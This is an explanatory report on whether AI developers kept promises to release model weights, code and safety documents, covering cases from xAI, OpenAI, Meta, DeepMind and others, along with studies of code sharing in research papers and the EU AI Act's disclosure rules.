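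Outsiders can sometimes prove that the published code doesn't match the live system. The August code removes posts older than 48 hours before ranking, so if people regularly found week-old posts from strangers in their For You feeds, that would reveal a mismatch. Outsiders could also check whether the next code update includes announced changes, such as the two Musk described in October, which Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Passing these tests would make the code more credible but wouldn't prove that X runs it, because many different programs could pass them.

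The outside review that Musk promised could provide much stronger evidence if X gave the reviewers enough access. They would need to build the program from the public source and compare it with the files on X's servers, including the settings and the trained model. They could then rerun a random sample of real feed requests with the published code and check whether the same posts came out in the same order. X would have to protect users' private data, and the reviewers would have to choose the servers and times themselves so that X couldn't prepare a special version.

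One review would not be enough because X was changing the code about once a week by early December, so a certificate from November might already describe an old system. Reviewers would need continuing access, or the ability to inspect, without warning X, an automatic record of every version it puts into use.

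## Promised model weights and research code: the record by developer

Promises to publish a model are easier to check than X's promise of regular updates, because outsiders only need to compare the due date with the release date. But developers rarely give an exact due date. Musk promised Grok 3 in "about 6 months", and Meta gave no date for its largest Llama model.

The table covers eleven promises from March 2024 to August 2026. The due date is the Sunday of the week if the developer named a week, 31 March for "early 2026", and four weeks after the promise for "the next few weeks". The last column lists what a user might have wanted but didn't get, whether or not the developer had promised it.

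| Promise | Made | Due | Delivered | Delay | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (xAI) | 11 Mar 2024 | 17 Mar 2024 | 17 Mar 2024 | None | Chatbot version, training code, data |
| AlphaFold 3 code and weights (Google DeepMind) | Mid-May 2024 | Mid-Nov 2024 | 11 Nov 2024 | None | Training code, commercial use |
| Five code repositories (DeepSeek) | 21 Feb 2025 | The next week | 24–28 Feb 2025 | None | The complete training code |
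| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | 31 Mar 2025 | "Coming months", later June | 5 Aug 2025 | 36 days after June | Base weights, training code, data |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Previewed 5 Apr 2025 | No date | Not released | Unknown | Everything |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 6 Aug 2025 | 17 Aug 2025 | 23 Aug 2025 | 6 days | Base weights, training code, data |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 23 Aug 2025 | About 23 Feb 2026 | Not released | 285 days by 5 Dec 2026 | Everything |
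| First large model (Reflection AI) | Oct 2025 | Early 2026 | 16 Oct 2026 | 199 days | Training code, data |
| "New open source models" (Meta) | 8 Apr 2026 | No date | 10 Aug 2026 | Unknown | Weights of the main model |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 3 Aug 2026 | 16 Aug 2026 | About 9 Aug 2026 | None | Image input |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 10 Aug 2026 | 7 Sep 2026 | 15 Oct 2026 | 38 days | Original weights, full evaluation report |

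Developers kept four promises on time and four late. Two of the promised models were still unreleased on 5 December 2026, and Meta never set a deadline for its "new open source models."

These numbers are not a success rate, because missed promises are easier to find than kept ones. People keep asking about Grok 3's missing weights, but the press rarely covers a release just because it arrived on time. Many successful releases also involved no earlier promise. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights on the day it launched the model. Some failures go uncounted too, because a little-known company can drop a plan without anyone noticing.

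### xAI: one release on time, one late and one missing

Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, which included sharing its technology. Eleven days later, on Monday 11 March, he wrote that xAI would open-source Grok that week. Grok-1 was released under the Apache 2.0 licence on Sunday 17 March, which was within the promised week, or a day late if weeks are counted from Sunday.

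The release contained a model with 314 billion parameters and example code for running it. TechEBlog's *xAI Grok 2.5 Open-Source Model Hugging Face* describes it as a raw base model. xAI had given the chatbot on X, which many people would have understood by "Grok", further training for conversation. It kept those weights private, so people could not run the chatbot at home. Researchers who wanted to train their own version may have preferred the base model.

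When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that, as a general rule, the company would open each version once the next one was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be stable enough within a few months for xAI to publish Grok 2. Only xAI could decide when Grok 3 was stable, so outsiders had no deadline to check.

Musk first gave a date on 6 August 2025, when he said xAI would publish Grok 2 the following week. He explained that staff had been busy with urgent problems. The weights came out on 23 August, six days after that week ended and about six months after he first described the rule.

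Musk announced the model as Grok 2.5. According to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, the release contained 42 files totaling about 500 GB, and running the model requires eight GPUs with at least 40 GB of memory each. TechEBlog reported that xAI had also published the source code. That is misleading because the release contained no training code and relied on SGLang, an existing program, to run the weights.

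In the same post, Musk promised to make Grok 3 openly available "in about 6 months". Many news reports repeated the promise, including Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* and one from People Matters, but far fewer followed it up. TechBriefly (2026) did on 10 February, two days after Musk answered "Yes" when asked on X whether Grok 3 would be made openly available. It wrote that this confirmation "fulfills" the August pledge, but only releasing the weights would fulfill it.

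There is no sign that xAI (later SpaceXAI) had released Grok 3's weights by 5 December 2026. The European Open Source AI Index still listed Grok 2 as its Grok entry on 27 August. That doesn't rule out a release in the autumn, but the release of such a well-known model would have made news, and no report of one has turned up. The promise was therefore about 285 days overdue.

Musk doesn't appear to have explained the delay. Lost revenue doesn't convincingly explain it, since the company had launched at least five newer main models by then. Under Musk's February 2025 rule, Grok 3's weights were due soon after Grok 4 came out that July.

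### OpenAI: two postponements and a release

On 31 March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model "in the coming months". The company asked developers what they wanted from the model and planned events to collect their feedback. It had not yet named the model or set a release date.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice. On 10 June, Altman said to expect it later in the summer but not in June, because the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, he wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed time for more safety tests, and did not know how long they would take.

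OpenAI released the model on 5 August as gpt-oss, in two sizes. Altman called it "the result of billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025). It arrived 127 days after the first announcement, 36 days after the end of June and 18 days after the end of the working week that Altman had named in July. It met the June promise of "later this summer", so whether it was late depends on which promise is used.

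Altman's first explanation can't be checked, because he didn't say what the researchers had done. The safety explanation has better support. OpenAI's worst-case tests compared gpt-oss with a model from Moonshot, whose first widely used open-weight model, Kimi K2, came out on 11 July, the day of the second postponement. At least some of the testing must therefore have taken place during the delay. OpenAI may also have wanted to compare gpt-oss with Kimi K2 on ordinary tasks, but that is speculation.

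OpenAI kept the base weights, training code and data private. It had promised only an open-weight model, so withholding them did not break its promise.

### Meta: a preview, a vague promise and a named model

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, the same day it released two smaller Llama 4 models for download. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta had used it to help train the smaller models. The company said it wasn't releasing Behemoth yet because training was still under way.

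"Not yet" is weaker than a promise, but Meta had published its earlier Llama models and had given no reason to expect that it would withhold Behemoth. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had moved its internal release target from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, that summer, and The New York Times reported in July that the division's leaders had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model instead.

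Meta launched its next main model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights. In *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Ars Technica called it a clean break from Llama. Meta had still not released Behemoth by December 2026 and seems to have abandoned it without a formal announcement.

At the Muse Spark launch in April, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include "new open source models", but he didn't name any or give a date. Meta kept this promise 124 days later, on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that it has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, and that Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs. Zuckerberg's wording didn't require Meta to publish Muse Spark, its main model, though developers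 who had hoped for that would not consider the promise kept.

Zuckerberg made a much more specific promise on 10 August, when he said Meta would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that they would arrive "in the next few weeks". In an essay published the same day, which Nolan (2026) put at 6,500 words in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Zuckerberg argued that American rules on training data were giving foreign developers an advantage.

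Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 before it had delivered the weights of 1.2. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 2 September the company would not say whether it would open version 1.3. This was frustrating for developers, but it meant Meta did not make another vague promise.

Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after the promise, under the name Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives no reason for the wait. It says Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and this training probably accounts for some of the delay.

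Because of the extra training, Meta also did not publish exactly what it had promised. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2, but its weights differ from those Meta uses in its own service. Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged a better model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the released model is much more likely to be a retrained Muse Spark 1.2, which would have lost only one point on the Artificial Analysis index. He notes that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had said in August that the company was preparing version 1.2 for release.

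Meta's change was reasonable. The original model ran behind Meta's own filters, and the model card for the open version describes it as more robust against misuse when people run it alone. Publishing the original weights would have kept the promise more literally but might have been less safe. But researchers still can't study the model that Meta's customers were using in August, and Meta could have told them then that the open version would be different.

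Meta released the weights under a restrictive custom licence. It published detailed safety results in the model card and made a new promise in the release post that a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

### Google DeepMind: code six months after the paper

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and possible drugs. *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper about the model on 8 May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use the model through a website, but they could run only a limited number of predictions a day and couldn't test new drug-like molecules of their own.

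More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter objecting to the decision. They argued that nobody could check or build on the results without the program, and that *Nature* normally expects authors to share code. DeepMind had published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, which made the change more noticeable. DeepMind said it had to balance scientific access against the work of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AlphaFold to develop drugs.

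Within days of the paper's publication, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, promised to release the model and its weights for academic use within six months. He said the team had to produce a version that could run without Google's internal systems. This plausibly explains part of the delay, since a program written for one company's data centers may depend on storage and scheduling tools that nobody else has.

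DeepMind published the code on 11 November, about six months after Kohli's promise and 187 days after the paper. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply to Google for the weights. DeepMind did not publish the training code. These limits were consistent with the promise, which covered only academic use.

Without waiting for DeepMind's release, other groups used the paper's detailed description of the method to build similar models. The startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Less than a week after DeepMind's release, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1 with its training code, under a licence that allowed commercial use. DeepMind kept its promise, but by then some of the people who had asked for the code had alternatives with fewer conditions.

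### DeepSeek: five repositories in five days

DeepSeek announced on Friday 21 February 2025 that it would open-source five repositories, starting the next week. It published something every day from Monday to Friday:

| Day | Main release | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | FlashMLA | Speeds up the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones |
| 25 February | DeepEP | Moves data between chips when a model is split across them |
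| 26 February | DeepGEMM | Multiplies large tables of numbers quickly at low precision |
| 27 February | DualPipe and EPLB | Schedule training work and spread it evenly across chips |
| 28 February | 3FS | Stores and retrieves the huge files used in training |

DeepSeek published eight repositories, counting some smaller companion projects. On Saturday it added a description of how it serves its models to customers, including an estimate of what the service would earn if every user paid full price.

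DeepSeek's promise was easier to keep than the length of this list suggests. The company said its own service already used the programs, so they worked before it announced them. It also chose which programs to release. They did not include the complete training code for a model, which DeepSeek had not promised.

DeepSeek explained in April 2025 why it couldn't publish its whole inference engine. The engine was a heavily modified early version of vLLM, a public program, and it depended on DeepSeek's internal systems. The small team didn't have time to maintain a public version, so the company decided to release separate parts and contribute its improvements to existing open-source projects. Developers with the same problem can often keep a promise to release one independent part within days, but they have to separate a whole system from the rest of their infrastructure before they can publish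 it.

### Alibaba, and the missing weights in Mozilla's chart

Mozilla's chart of the ten highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 labels each as open weights, closed, or "weights promised, not shipped". Muse Spark 1.2 is the best match for the last category. Meta had promised its weights three weeks earlier, and the model was strong enough to be in the top ten, since Lambert places the slightly weaker open version above GLM-5.2. If this match is right, Meta published the missing weights, in altered form, on 15 October.

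Qwen3.8-Max would have been in the same category a month earlier. Alibaba previewed the model in Shanghai on 19 July and opened it to developers worldwide on 3 August. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) reported that day that Alibaba planned to release the weights the following week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says they came out within a week of the launch, so Alibaba was on time, perhaps a little early.

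*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max as handling both images and text, and the open version as handling only text. The difference is easy to miss because both versions have the same name and 2.4 trillion parameters. The release was still the first time Alibaba had published the weights of a model from its top "Max" tier.

In another case of promised weights, Lambert noted on October 17 that Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 and its test scores but had not yet released the weights. Announcing scores first lets a company attract attention before its competitors do, but it can backfire, as it did when Meta published the weights of a stronger model that same week.

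### Reflection AI: $2 billion for an open model

Some newer companies have made openness part of their case to investors. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $8 billion, to build a leading open-weight model. Nvidia contributed about $800 million, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*.

Reflection said it planned to publish the weights but keep the datasets and full training process private, so that it could sell services to companies and governments. Withholding the training code would therefore not break a promise.

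Reflection was less reliable about dates. Its first target for a release was early 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *Inside Reflection* that the company's technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, told an audience in Davos in January that it hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later that year. The forecasting company FutureSearch later found that Reflection had long since missed its early-2026 target and still had no public model. FutureSearch's median forecast for a release was late January 2027, with only about a 10% chance of one by 15 October 2026.

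Reflection beat that forecast by releasing Beam 1.0 on 16 October, 199 days after the end of March but within the year Antonoglou had named. But the model fell far short of his hopes. FutureSearch reports that it scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index and came 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed there.

A shortage of chips may have contributed to the delay, but Reflection said when it raised the money that it had already secured a computing cluster. It later spent roughly $150 million a month renting more capacity from SpaceX. The release date was probably also a compromise between quality and time. Reflection could have waited for a better model, as Meta did with Behemoth, but it might then have released nothing. By publishing Beam, Reflection kept its promise to open the weights but missed its more ambitious goal.

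When Murati announced Thinking Machines' $2 billion funding round in July 2025, she said the company's first product would include a significant open-source component and arrive within a couple of months. The product, a model-training service called Tinker, launched on 1 October with a public library of example code. The company published the weights of Inkling the following July. It also promised to release the smaller version after testing, according to Axios, but set no date.

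### Deadlines, named files and responsible teams

A promise with a deadline might seem more likely to be kept. The eleven cases give some support to this, but the length of the wait seems to matter more:

| Time allowed | Promises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks or less | Grok-1, DeepSeek's repositories, Grok 2, Qwen3.8-Max | Three on time, one 6 days late |
| Longer | AlphaFold 3, OpenAI's model, Grok 3, Reflection's model, Muse Spark 1.2 | One on time, three 36 to 199 days late, one not released |
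| No deadline | Behemoth, Meta's "new open source models" | One not released, one after 124 days |

This is probably because companies set short deadlines when the work is nearly finished. DeepSeek was already using its programs, Alibaba was already selling Qwen3.8-Max, and xAI had trained both Grok-1 and Grok 2 long before it promised them. Reflection still had to train its model and could not have released it within a week, whatever deadline it set. A short deadline is therefore mainly evidence that the files already exist.

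Naming the model in a promise seems to do little to ensure that the company publishes it, as Grok 3 and Behemoth show, but it makes a substitution easier to notice. Outsiders could see that Muse Spark Open was a changed version of Muse Spark 1.2 only because Zuckerberg had specified version 1.2. Meta could keep a promise of "new open source models" by publishing whichever ones it chose. A company can also release a named model with fewer functions, as Alibaba did with its text-only release of Qwen3.8-Max, so a careful promise would also list the functions that the download will include.

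AlphaFold 3 and Grok 3 most clearly show the effect of having a responsible team. Both were promised within about six months. For AlphaFold 3, Kohli led the research division that had to do the work, described what remained and specified who would be able to use the result. Musk named no one at xAI who would prepare Grok 3, although publishing finished weights is usually simpler than rewriting a program to run on other people's computers. More than 1,000 scientists also pressed DeepMind to deliver, many of them likely users and future colleagues of its researchers. Fewer people had a practical need for an old version of Grok.

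Teams can also break up after promising a release. Both unreleased models came from organisations that changed a great deal after the announcement. Meta handed its main AI work to a new division within months of previewing Behemoth, and all of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by March 2026, just after Grok 3 was due. Both companies could still have released the models, since they owned the files, but the people who knew how to prepare them may have gone, and their replacements had newer models to work on. Anyone relying on a promise due more than a few months away should find out who is responsible for it and check occasionally that they still work there.

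## Promises counted across many companies and papers

The eleven promises about particular models don't give a success rate. To calculate one, researchers check every member of a fixed group, such as the companies that signed a pledge or the papers at a conference. They cover far more promises but look at each only briefly, so the results depend heavily on what they accept as proof that a promise was kept.

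### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish reports on what their models can do.

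*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point on a question only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

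The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. Companies that made no such models got the points automatically, which raised the average; the eight that did make them averaged 84%. All sixteen companies also reported what their models could do, which is useful to the public but also good advertising.

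The companies that signed did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven scored zero, but this is weak evidence that their weights were unprotected. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so other developers could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

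The average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse. A reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to announce it.

Wang and colleagues scored companies generously where the wording of a commitment was vague. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company could argue that a weaker new model was exempt. The scores are best read as a measure of how much companies had publicly shown by the end of 2024. They don't measure whether the companies would have behaved differently without the commitments.

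### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for and how it will respond. The deadline was a summit in Paris that opened on 10 February 2025, and by then twenty companies had signed.

Two organisations checked the results within weeks of the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F. The research organisation METR kept a list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that covered all twenty. Their counts give quite different impressions:

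| What counted as keeping the promise | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly fulfilling every part of it (Midas, February 2025) | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| Publishing a framework for severe risks (METR, March 2025) | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| The same, plus partial documents from IBM and Samsung | 14 of 20 | 70% |

Meta and xAI account for some of the difference. METR listed a framework for each, although xAI's was a draft, while Midas found that neither had done everything it promised.

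Companies that missed the deadline were slow to catch up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November that eight of the twenty still hadn't kept the promise. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (also called Z.AI), still lacked a full published framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu also helped write the framework for open-weight models that Tse and colleagues published in November, but that framework is a proposal for developers in general.

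Publishing a framework is also a fairly low bar. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

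The frameworks' wording matters more here than the scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Outsiders can hardly prove that a company failed to consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such language makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

Companies can also rewrite a framework before anyone tests it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. A company that continues past the old limit would break its original pledge but might comply with the new one, so auditors have to state which version they used.

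### Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Promises to publish a model card have a natural deadline, because people need the safety information when they start using the model. Google missed that deadline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had already signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which both call for public reports on safety tests. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should also explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks.

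| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google lets anyone use the model for free, with no model card | 0 |
| 3 April | Google explains that it considers the release "experimental" | 9 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds that outside testers took part, without naming them | 34 |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report | About 3 months |

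Most of these dates come from two documents by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and *Open Letter Background Information*. Fortune (2025) also reported the missing card in April and called it an apparent violation of Google's public commitments. Google said any suggestion that it had broken them was "inaccurate".

The "experimental" label is a poor reason for the delay. It might justify a short, provisional card, but it doesn't change the risks the model poses to the public. If the label were enough to justify a delay, a company could postpone any card indefinitely by keeping the label.

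Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation in Google's late model card "meager", Fortune reported. PauseAI considers the card's lateness a violation of the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but accuses Google of explicitly breaking them by not saying whether governments were involved in testing, even when reporters asked.

British lawmakers took up the complaint in August and accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Fortune quoted the company's reply that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. But Google has also said it shared the model with the institute only after the March launch, so the institute's tests can't have influenced the decision to release it.

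In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. It also promised regular reports on tests for dangerous abilities, "including one coming soon". The introduction to the 9 May version no longer included that promise. Google may have decided to publish the results in some other form, but anyone who read only the later version wouldn't have known about the promise.

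It isn't clear that Google published its cards any faster in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C for sharing information, and the July 2026 edition raised this to a B-. Meta also improved, while the other six companies graded both times got worse. However, none of the ten indicators behind this grade is specifically about how soon a card follows a launch. They cover subjects such as incident reports, published system prompts and positions on regulation. An outsider could answer the question directly by using public pages to list the launch date and card date of every main model.

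### Research papers that promise code

Researchers often promise to publish their code once a conference accepts their paper. Reviewers sometimes count such a promise in a paper's favour, but the code isn't due until after they have made their decision. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out in *Position* that it is easy to find repositories that still say "code coming soon" more than a year later.

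Researchers have worried about this since well before the current AI boom. The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* describes an early study in which Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting looked for the code behind 601 papers on computer systems and tried to build it into a working program. They called success "weak repeatability" because a program can build without producing the results in the paper.

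*Shoulders of Giants* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few direct counts of broken promises. It covers papers on language technology, and in more than 30% of those analysed, the authors had not released what they promised. A promise counted as broken if the paper gave no link, the link was dead or the repository didn't contain the promised item. Authors kept their promises about code more often than their promises about datasets.

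That rate is probably too high for the whole field. The researchers took similar numbers of papers on widely used languages and on languages with few digital resources, where missing data was more common. They also clicked each link only once, so a temporary fault would have counted as a broken promise. On the other hand, they accepted any repository that had the right kind of files, even if some of the promised material was missing.

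Hicsonmez and colleagues covered many more papers but counted links instead of promises. They used a language model to look for code links in 55,377 papers from five leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision between 2021 and 2025. Their software then tried to download each repository, and the language model examined the contents. Adding up their figures for 2025 gives these totals:

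| Papers from 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 17,908 | 100% |
| With an apparent link to code | 14,885 | 83% |
| With a repository that could be downloaded | 10,478 | 59% |
| With training or test code in the repository | 8,432 | 47% |
| With the trained model's weights | 3,682 | 21% |

About 43% of the apparent links therefore led to no code. Not all of these were broken promises, because the language model sometimes mislabeled a link to another tool as a link to the paper's own repository. This error seems to have been most common at the NeurIPS conference, where the model found a code link in 96% of papers and 41% of those links failed. The 47% figure for papers with training or test code is more reliable, since leaving out NeurIPS lowers it only to 46%.

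The researchers adjusted the language model's instructions until its judgments matched human judgments on 100 papers. They believe the remaining errors slightly overstate how much code is available.

A smaller sample checked in August 2026 gave a similar result. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) looked at 104 papers about using AI to confirm software flaws and found public material for 59, or 57%. Two more had working links when the audit began, but these expired before the auditors could download the files. Both papers had used a service that hosts anonymous copies for reviewers, and their authors apparently never replaced the temporary links with permanent ones.

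Carelessness explains other failures too. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), the links that didn't work typically contained typos or led to a private repository or an author's profile page. Those authors may well have believed they had published their code.

### Whether the published code works

Published code doesn't always run. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) tested 100 packages from papers at a leading software engineering conference, choosing ones that contained something to run. After about 650 hours of work, they found that 40 ran completely, 24 ran in part and 36 didn't run at all. Only 13 of the 40 worked without changes, and only 14 reproduced the original results.

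These researchers each had more than a decade of programming experience, so an ordinary reader would probably have managed fewer. Software engineers might also package their code better than most scientists do. Even so, one package that users couldn't run had passed an official check and received the conference's "available" and "reusable" badges.

In machine learning, failures to reproduce a result are harder to interpret because an attempt may fail for lack of time or computing resources. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce 133 results from conference papers. It ran the code successfully for 48, or 36%. The agent classified 68 of the 85 failures as requiring no action from the authors, and the most common difficulty it met was a lack of time or computing resources. Excluding those 68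 raises the success rate to 74%. Three of the successful runs produced outputs that were incomplete or didn't match the paper.

In a much larger exercise from 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face invited people to reproduce papers from the ICML conference with coding agents. The rules, in Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), let participants choose their own papers, which may have favoured work that was cheap to test. Abubakar Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers, and that participants fully reproduced 266 (12%).

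Many attempts were inconclusive because files were missing or the participants had the resources for only a small test, so the 12% doesn't show that the other 88% were wrong. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

User complaints are another source of evidence, but they are a poor measure of how often code fails. *ReproRepo* (2026) started with 12,686 machine-learning papers and selected 1,149 whose users had reported on GitHub that they had trouble reproducing the results. That is 9%, but this figure misses problems in code that nobody has tried. A few popular repositories accounted for a large share of the reports.

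Missing code doesn't always prevent others from checking a result. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a researcher tried to rewrite the programs for 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. The researcher succeeded with 63.5% of them, though this took far more work than downloading a repository would have.

### How the counting rules change the rate

Suppose a conference accepts 200 papers, and the authors of 120 promise to publish their code. When the conference opens, 60 have done so. A year later the number is 84, and the code from 36 of those papers runs. Researchers could report any of these rates:

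| What counts as success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code is public when the conference opens | 120 promises | 50% |
| Code is public a year later | 120 promises | 70% |
| Code is public a year later | All 200 papers | 42% |
| Code runs a year later | 120 promises | 30% |
| Code runs a year later | 84 papers with public code | 43% |

All five figures are correct. Any of the rates based on 120 promises can be used to judge whether authors keep their promises, but the 42% is more useful to someone hoping to build on a typical paper from the conference.

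Studies can report very different rates of code release for the same conferences. *Paper2Code* (2025) found code for only 19.5% of papers at three machine-learning conferences in 2024, while Hicsonmez and colleagues' figures for the same conferences and year work out to 49%. *Paper2Code* counted a paper only if its abstract contained a GitHub link, and many authors put the link elsewhere.

The definition of code sharing can even affect whether it seems to be declining. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked fall in code sharing at every conference in 2025. Their detailed figures show that the share of papers with training code fell at all five conferences, and from 45% to 40% across the four held in both 2024 and 2025. But the share with either training or test code barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.2%, and it rose slightly at ICML. Authors were still publishing code about as often, but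 less of it allowed others to repeat the training.

The date of a check can raise or lower the measured rate of kept promises, because an early check misses code published late and a late check misses code that has since disappeared. Muttakin and colleagues tested the links in software engineering papers and found that 94% of those from 2024 worked, compared with 36% of those from 2015. Some of the older code was probably available for years, as promised, before a university closed a web page or a hosting service shut down.

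Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors who want credit for publishing code supply a link with the final version of their paper. Before the conference opened, a reviewer would confirm that the repository contained the expected software, and the conference would show the result next to the paper. The reviewer wouldn't test whether the code worked, but every promise would have the same deadline and somebody responsible for checking it.

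## What the law requires, and what happens when a promise is missed

A conference can refuse credit to authors who never post their code, but a government can fine a company only if a law covers what the company failed to do. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers to publish certain documents, but not code or weights. Other laws limit what developers may release or send abroad, and general rules on deception and contracts determine when a broken promise is unlawful.

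### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Article 53 gives developers four main duties:

| What the developer must prepare | Who receives it | Are open-source models exempt? |
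|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on the model, its training and its tests | Regulators, on request | Yes |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build on the model | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | No duty to publish | No |
| A summary of the training content | The public | No |

Developers have to publish only the summary, not the data itself. The Commission's template asks them to list the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by volume. Apertus 1.0 came with documentation that followed the template, as Xu and colleagues note, but its developers also published the data, which the Act did not require.

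To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence fails this test if it bans commercial use or requires users above a certain size to get separate permission, so Kimi K3 and Llama 4 probably would not qualify, although anyone can download them.

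The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Training the larger Apertus 1.5 model took about 7 × 10^24, below the threshold, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token (6 × 70 billion parameters × 17 trillion tokens). Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models.

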